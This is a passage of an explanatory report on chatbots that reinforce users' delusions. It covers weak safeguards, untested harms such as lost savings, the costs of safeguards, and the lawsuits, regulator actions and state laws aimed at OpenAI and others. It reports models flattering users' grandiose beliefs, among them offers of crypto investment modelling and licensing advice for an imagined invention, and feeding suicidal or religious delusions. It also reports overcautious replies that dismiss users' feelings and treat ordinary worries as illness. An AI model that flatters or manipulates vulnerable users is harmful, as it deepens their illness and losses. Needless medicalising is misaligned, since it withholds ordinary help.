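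Anthropic's reports show that progress can reverse. The company found that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and it largely corrected this by changing the instructions the models receive on its website. It described the safety test results for Mythos 5.1, which followed in September, as mixed, and website instructions again helped. A company can change these instructions quickly, but the changes do not automatically reach other businesses' products that use the same model.

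The evidence for the other safeguards is thinner:

- **Break reminders.** ChatGPT encourages teenagers to take a break after long use. OpenAI's tests of teenage protections score the model's replies, so they can't show whether a teenager who sees the message stops. Platformer notes that users can easily ignore such messages. A manic person at three in the morning seems especially likely to do so.
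- **Crisis routing.** OpenAI built a router that moves sensitive conversations to a model that reasons for longer. Kirgis and colleagues point out that researchers have no way to test it at scale. DelusionEval's finding that extra reasoning barely helped GPT-5.4 is a reason for caution, although the router may also switch to a better model.
- **Retiring models.** GPT-4o is gone from ChatGPT, and Transluce says the other models of that generation are gone from their makers' apps too. Developers can still use them, so an outside product may still run on one.
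- **Memory controls.** ChatGPT users can delete saved memories, turn the feature off or open a temporary chat. This should stop an old delusion from entering a new chat, but neither DelusionEval nor the Princeton audit compared the same chatbot with memory on and off. It also depends on the user wanting to forget, and someone who believes the chatbot is a conscious companion may see that as killing it.

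### Savings and family

None of the results above, including DelusionEval's, measures whether a chatbot encourages someone to spend their savings or break with their relatives. The closest measures are indirect. Aquilina and colleagues counted suggestions to seek support, including from family and friends, and OpenAI tests for unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. A model could do well on both measures and still tell a user to borrow money for a worthless invention.

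eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* comes nearer to the question of spending. It describes a psychiatrist and a psychologist who played patients with various conditions. One claimed to be "the next Einstein" and to have discovered something called Digitospirit. ChatGPT-5 went along with this and offered to model related cryptocurrency investments. The incident shows that the model could connect a delusion to money, but a few role-played chats give no rate.

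In one DelusionEval example, a real user asked for an optimistic valuation of their projects, adding that they were a great salesman. A Claude Opus model gave one and suggested licensing a supposed code-breaking invention to "nation-states, defense contractors, and Big Tech". DelusionEval scored this as attributing grand significance to the user's ideas, but did not mark the financial advice separately. Published accounts of people's losses rarely quote invented commercial promises like this one.

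Researchers could test for this with the method Aquilina and colleagues used. In one conversation, a user would ask whether to borrow €20,000 for an invention that only the chatbot had tested. In a matched conversation, the user would have paying customers and an engineer's report. A good model would recommend an independent check in the first case without discouraging a sound business in the second. Conversations about relatives would also need matched pairs, because the right answer depends on whether a parent is worried or violent.

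Better replies may also fail to help the person. Morrin (2026) argues that safety research should measure how people are doing after they use a chatbot, such as their certainty, openness to contrary evidence, and sleep. For financial harm, researchers could ask whether people went on to spend the money.

### What safeguards cost

#### False alarms and coldness

The only method that reduced support for delusions depended on the model correctly judging whether the user was deluded, and some models often got this wrong. Aquilina and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B wrongly classified the user as deluded in 62% of messages from people who were only distressed, while OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages.

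Models that are less likely to support delusions can still dismiss the user's emotions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were about equally unlikely to support a delusion, but Haiku scored 0.71 on a two-point scale of dismissing the user's emotions, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.5. Raters agreed only weakly about dismissiveness, so the exact figures are uncertain. On day 3 of the 30-day test, Haiku began recommending that the user step away, when the script had barely progressed beyond mild oddities. The researchers call this premature medicalisation. Someone who gets that reply to an ordinary worry may move to a more agreeable chatbot.

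Anthropic measures a version of this problem that it calls "wet blanket" responses, meaning replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. In Claude Sonnet 5, sycophancy fell markedly while wet blanket responses rose slightly. That trade-off seems worthwhile, and GPT-5.5's results suggest that a model can be safe without being cold. In the 30-day test, Claude Opus 4.5 also combined frequent reassurance with frequent advice to step away.

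#### Privacy

A system can't detect a delusional spiral across many chats without examining them. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) reports that Moore and colleagues proposed filters to flag potentially harmful use, but acknowledged that privacy concerns could be an obstacle. The people most in need of help may also be the most alarmed by monitoring. Allan Brooks thought a security agency was watching him, and a notice that the system had flagged his conversations might have seemed like proof.

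Researchers also need some of this data. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats to help make Transluce's simulations realistic, then shared anonymised patterns instead of the conversations. This protects users better than sharing transcripts, but outsiders can't check how well the patterns represent the conversations.

#### Fiction

Dennis Biesma asked ChatGPT to play a character from his thriller, and Micky Small wanted help with scripts. A chatbot that refused all role play would have rejected both of these ordinary creative requests. But requests for fiction can also hide a crisis. Transluce found that recent models would still help with stories about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves. Some replies included both advice to seek support and the troubling text.

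A chatbot can treat a romantic message as creative writing instead of refusing to engage. In one DelusionEval passage, a user wrote a love scene addressed to the chatbot. GPT-5.4 answered as the lover, while GPT-5.4 Mini praised the writing, continued the scene and offered to turn it into a polished poem. Mini's reply helps a writer just as much, and it gives a lonely user less reason to think that the chatbot loves them.

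## What are courts and regulators being asked to decide?

The people suing OpenAI want courts to find that ChatGPT was a dangerous product and that the company must pay for the harm it caused. As far as is publicly known, no court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable for a user's delusion, debts or death. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco. Regulators have also sued or opened investigations. Some states have passed chatbot laws, but these do little for adults who lose their savings or their families.

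### The claims against OpenAI

Allan Brooks's suit makes all four of the main claims, including defective design. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Brooks's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project allege that GPT-4o failed both tests because it had features meant to keep people talking and nothing that automatically ended a harmful conversation.

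Failure to warn means that a company knew or could have known of a danger and did not tell its customers. Both this claim and defective design can rest on strict liability, under which a product's maker may have to pay damages even if it was careful. Negligence requires carelessness, and Brooks's complaint alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to release GPT-4o sooner.

The claim of unlicensed practice is the most unusual. California requires a licence to practise psychology, and the complaint alleges that ChatGPT practised without one by using open-ended questions and "clinical empathy" to change how Brooks felt and behaved. A supportive friend does much the same, so a court may require conduct closer to treatment. Other plaintiffs have stronger facts on this point. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a suit over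 advice on treating a man's mental health problems. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, a woman's parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive.

A design claim is more convincing if the company could have built something safer. Brooks's lawyers point out that ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce a whole copyrighted book, and argue that it could have stopped his conversation too. They also cite Adler's test of OpenAI's own detection tools on one of Brooks's chats. Of more than 200 messages from ChatGPT, the tools flagged 83% for over-validation and 91% for affirming that the user was unique. So OpenAI could probably have detected the flattery. But a delusion is harder to recognise than a copyrighted text, and an automatic cut-off would also end conversations with some people who were not deluded.

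OpenAI's statements may help Brooks. In August 2025 the company acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations. A support agent wrote to Brooks that his experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement." Both statements came after his crisis, so they don't establish what OpenAI knew in May.

The complaint also contains mistakes. One passage mentions the loss of "her job and apartment", apparently left over from another plaintiff's case. Another credits OpenAI with the experiments on apologies that Cheng and colleagues ran.

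### The main lawsuits

Brooks's was one of seven suits that two legal groups filed in California on 6 November 2025. Four concern people who died by suicide. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) gives their ages as 17, 23, 26 and 48. The other three plaintiffs are Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin. *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025) lists involuntary commitment, damaged reputations and debt among the survivors' harms. Irwin, a 30-year-old autistic man from Wisconsin with no previous diagnosis of mental illness, says ChatGPT convinced him that he could bend time (Steakin, *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis*, 2025). He spent more than 60 days in hospital.

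Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. OpenAI gave a fuller defence that month in an earlier case, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. It denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, arguing that he had broken its terms of use, that he had suicidal thoughts before he started using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had suggested many times that he seek help.

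Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old from Alabama, died by suicide in June 2025, and her family sued a year later. Dupré (2026) reports that she first used ChatGPT for emails and expenses. The family alleges that it later fed grandiose religious delusions and encouraged her death. OpenAI did not reply to Dupré's request for comment.

Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, sued in July 2026. Ars Technica (2026) reports that he came to believe that he was Jesus and then that ChatGPT was God, and that he finally attempted suicide. In his logs, ChatGPT continued the conversation after he wrote that he was worried he was delusional. He needed six months before he felt ready to read the logs.

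On 16 October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, alleges that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced his son that life was suffering. Mariah Hill wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, and Garrett Works wanted a reliable source of information. Both allege that months of manipulation left them with "AI-induced psychosis", from which they are now recovering. These descriptions come from the plaintiffs' lawyers. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Habib's father says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. That count is evidence of the topics discussed, but doesn't establish how the conversations affected his son.

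### What judges have ruled so far

Most known rulings are about procedure. The San Francisco Superior Court's February order, *Order Re* (2026), coordinated twelve cases under one judge. OpenAI supported this, while the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it. The order also paused the cases until that judge took over, which stopped OpenAI from asking for early dismissal in the meantime.

In April a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit on behalf of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, OpenAI had objected that his family was also suing in state court. The judge therefore did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

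### Is a chatbot's reply a product or speech?

Strict liability applies to products, and American courts have usually refused to treat the ideas in a book, such as bad financial advice, as a product. The plaintiffs therefore base their claims on features such as memory, flattery and the lack of a cut-off, rather than on particular sentences. That distinction may be hard to maintain at trial, because a chatbot flatters users through the sentences it writes.

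OpenAI could also argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's output. Character.AI, the companion app, tried this defence when a family sued over a teenager's death. The judge rejected it at an early stage and let most of the family's claims proceed, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. Mondaq notes that the case settled before the court reached the merits, so the ruling gives other judges little guidance.

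The plaintiffs may not need to win the argument over product liability. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* points out that the plaintiff won on negligence even though the court would not extend product liability to social media. Brooks has pleaded both strict liability and negligence, so he could lose on strict liability and still have a case, but he would then have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

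Another federal law, Section 230, protects websites from liability for what other people post. Congress wrote it with human users in mind, and courts have not settled whether it covers text that a company's own model generates.

### Was it the chatbot or an illness?

A plaintiff in California generally has to show that the product was a "substantial factor" in the harm, not that it was the only cause. Courts also usually hold a defendant responsible for making an existing illness worse. Lines's bipolar disorder therefore does not defeat his claim.

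The scientific evidence creates different problems for different plaintiffs. Irwin says he had no previous mental illness, so he may need experts to persuade a jury that a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic. The evidence for that is weak. There is better evidence that chatbots worsen an existing illness, which Lines can use, but OpenAI can argue that he would have become manic anyway.

Financial losses complicate the question of what a chatbot caused. Suppose a man with bipolar disorder spent about $10,000 in each of two earlier manic episodes, then $60,000 in a third, when ChatGPT was praising his invention. He might claim the $50,000 difference. OpenAI could reply that he spent more because the third episode was longer or because he had a higher credit limit by then. Dated chat logs and bank statements would be much better evidence than memory.

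To win a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff also has to show that a warning would have made a difference. Brooks has a fairly good argument because he kept asking ChatGPT whether the work was real, but it is weakened by the fact that he carried on after his brother clearly warned him.

### What do the terms of use do?

According to Brooks's complaint, OpenAI's terms require arbitration, a private process without a jury. They also limit the company's total liability to $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. Under that limit, someone who had paid $240 for a year of ChatGPT Plus and lost $12,000 on a project could recover at most $240.

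Brooks's lawyers argue that the terms are invalid. They say Brooks never saw them, and that new users accept them by clicking a large black "Continue" button below a faint line of text that links to the terms. Courts often enforce terms that people haven't read, but notice of the terms has to be reasonably clear. California does not let companies use a contract to escape liability for their own fraud or deliberate harm, which gives plaintiffs a reason to allege that OpenAI acted intentionally. Relatives who sue over a death may find it easier to avoid the terms, since many never accepted them.

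### Can someone who lost only money recover it?

People who lost only money usually can't recover it through negligence or strict liability. These claims are mainly for injury and damaged property, and courts tend to leave purely financial losses to contract law, where the $100 limit would apply. Someone who spent weeks in hospital can claim for the injury and for lost wages along with it. A founder who stayed well but put €20,000 into an app because ChatGPT praised it has a much weaker case.

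There are exceptions for careless accountants, who can owe a client for a purely financial loss, and for anyone who commits fraud. But OpenAI never agreed to act as the founder's accountant, and fraud generally requires a false statement made knowingly or recklessly. The law on unlicensed practice doesn't solve this problem for Brooks, because he brings that claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. Private plaintiffs can use that law to get back money they paid the defendant and to stop a practice, but not to collect ordinary damages. Madden might recover her subscription fees that way, but not the $75,000 in debt she alleges.

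Estrangement is even harder to sue over. A spouse can sometimes sue for lost companionship when their partner is seriously injured, but California long ago abolished suits against outsiders for luring a spouse away.

People around the user may have claims of their own if the user threatens or attacks them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes an anonymous plaintiff who says ChatGPT worsened a stalker's delusions. The plaintiff wants a court to order safeguards against reinforcing delusions and to stop ChatGPT from producing psychological assessments of identifiable people. In a suit over a Florida shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

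### Attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from American states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They used "delusional outputs" to mean false or misleading text, a broader category than text that feeds a user's delusion. They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits that the companies could not suppress, and direct notices to users who had received harmful replies. Such a notice could have reached Brooks before he wrote to the security agencies, if a system had recognised the problem in time. The letter is not binding, but the attorneys general warned in it that such outputs might break existing state laws.

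Some states have since gone to court. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 14 October, eight more attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that these suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and that many of the claims echo those the states had just settled with Meta. The Meta settlement was about teenagers, so these suits may do less for adults. States have an advantage over Brooks or Lines because, in a consumer protection case, they can generally seek penalties for misleading the public without proving what made any one person ill.

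The FTC is using similar powers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. The commission reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC has not announced any findings. It has not said whether the inquiry covers delusions or financial losses, although users and relatives had complained to it about ChatGPT.

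### State chatbot laws

Legislators wrote the early state laws mainly with companion apps, therapy and suicide in mind. These laws apply unevenly to a product like ChatGPT, as three of them show.

| Law | Does it reach general-purpose chatbots? | Does it protect adults? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law (in force November 2025) | Unclear; it exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help | Yes | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts; remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human |
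| California's SB 243 (in force January 2026) | Probably, if the chatbot can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Partly; break reminders are only for known minors | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if users might be misled; have a protocol on suicide and self-harm |
| Illinois's AI therapy law (in force August 2025) | Only if the company offers therapy | Yes | No AI therapy without a licensed professional |

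The California law lets injured users sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But they would have to show that the loss resulted from a breach of one of the law's duties, and none of those duties concerns chatbots praising a worthless invention or advising users to avoid their parents.

New York's reminder every three hours that a chatbot is not human would have done little for Brooks or James. Both already knew they were talking to a machine, although James believed that ChatGPT was conscious.
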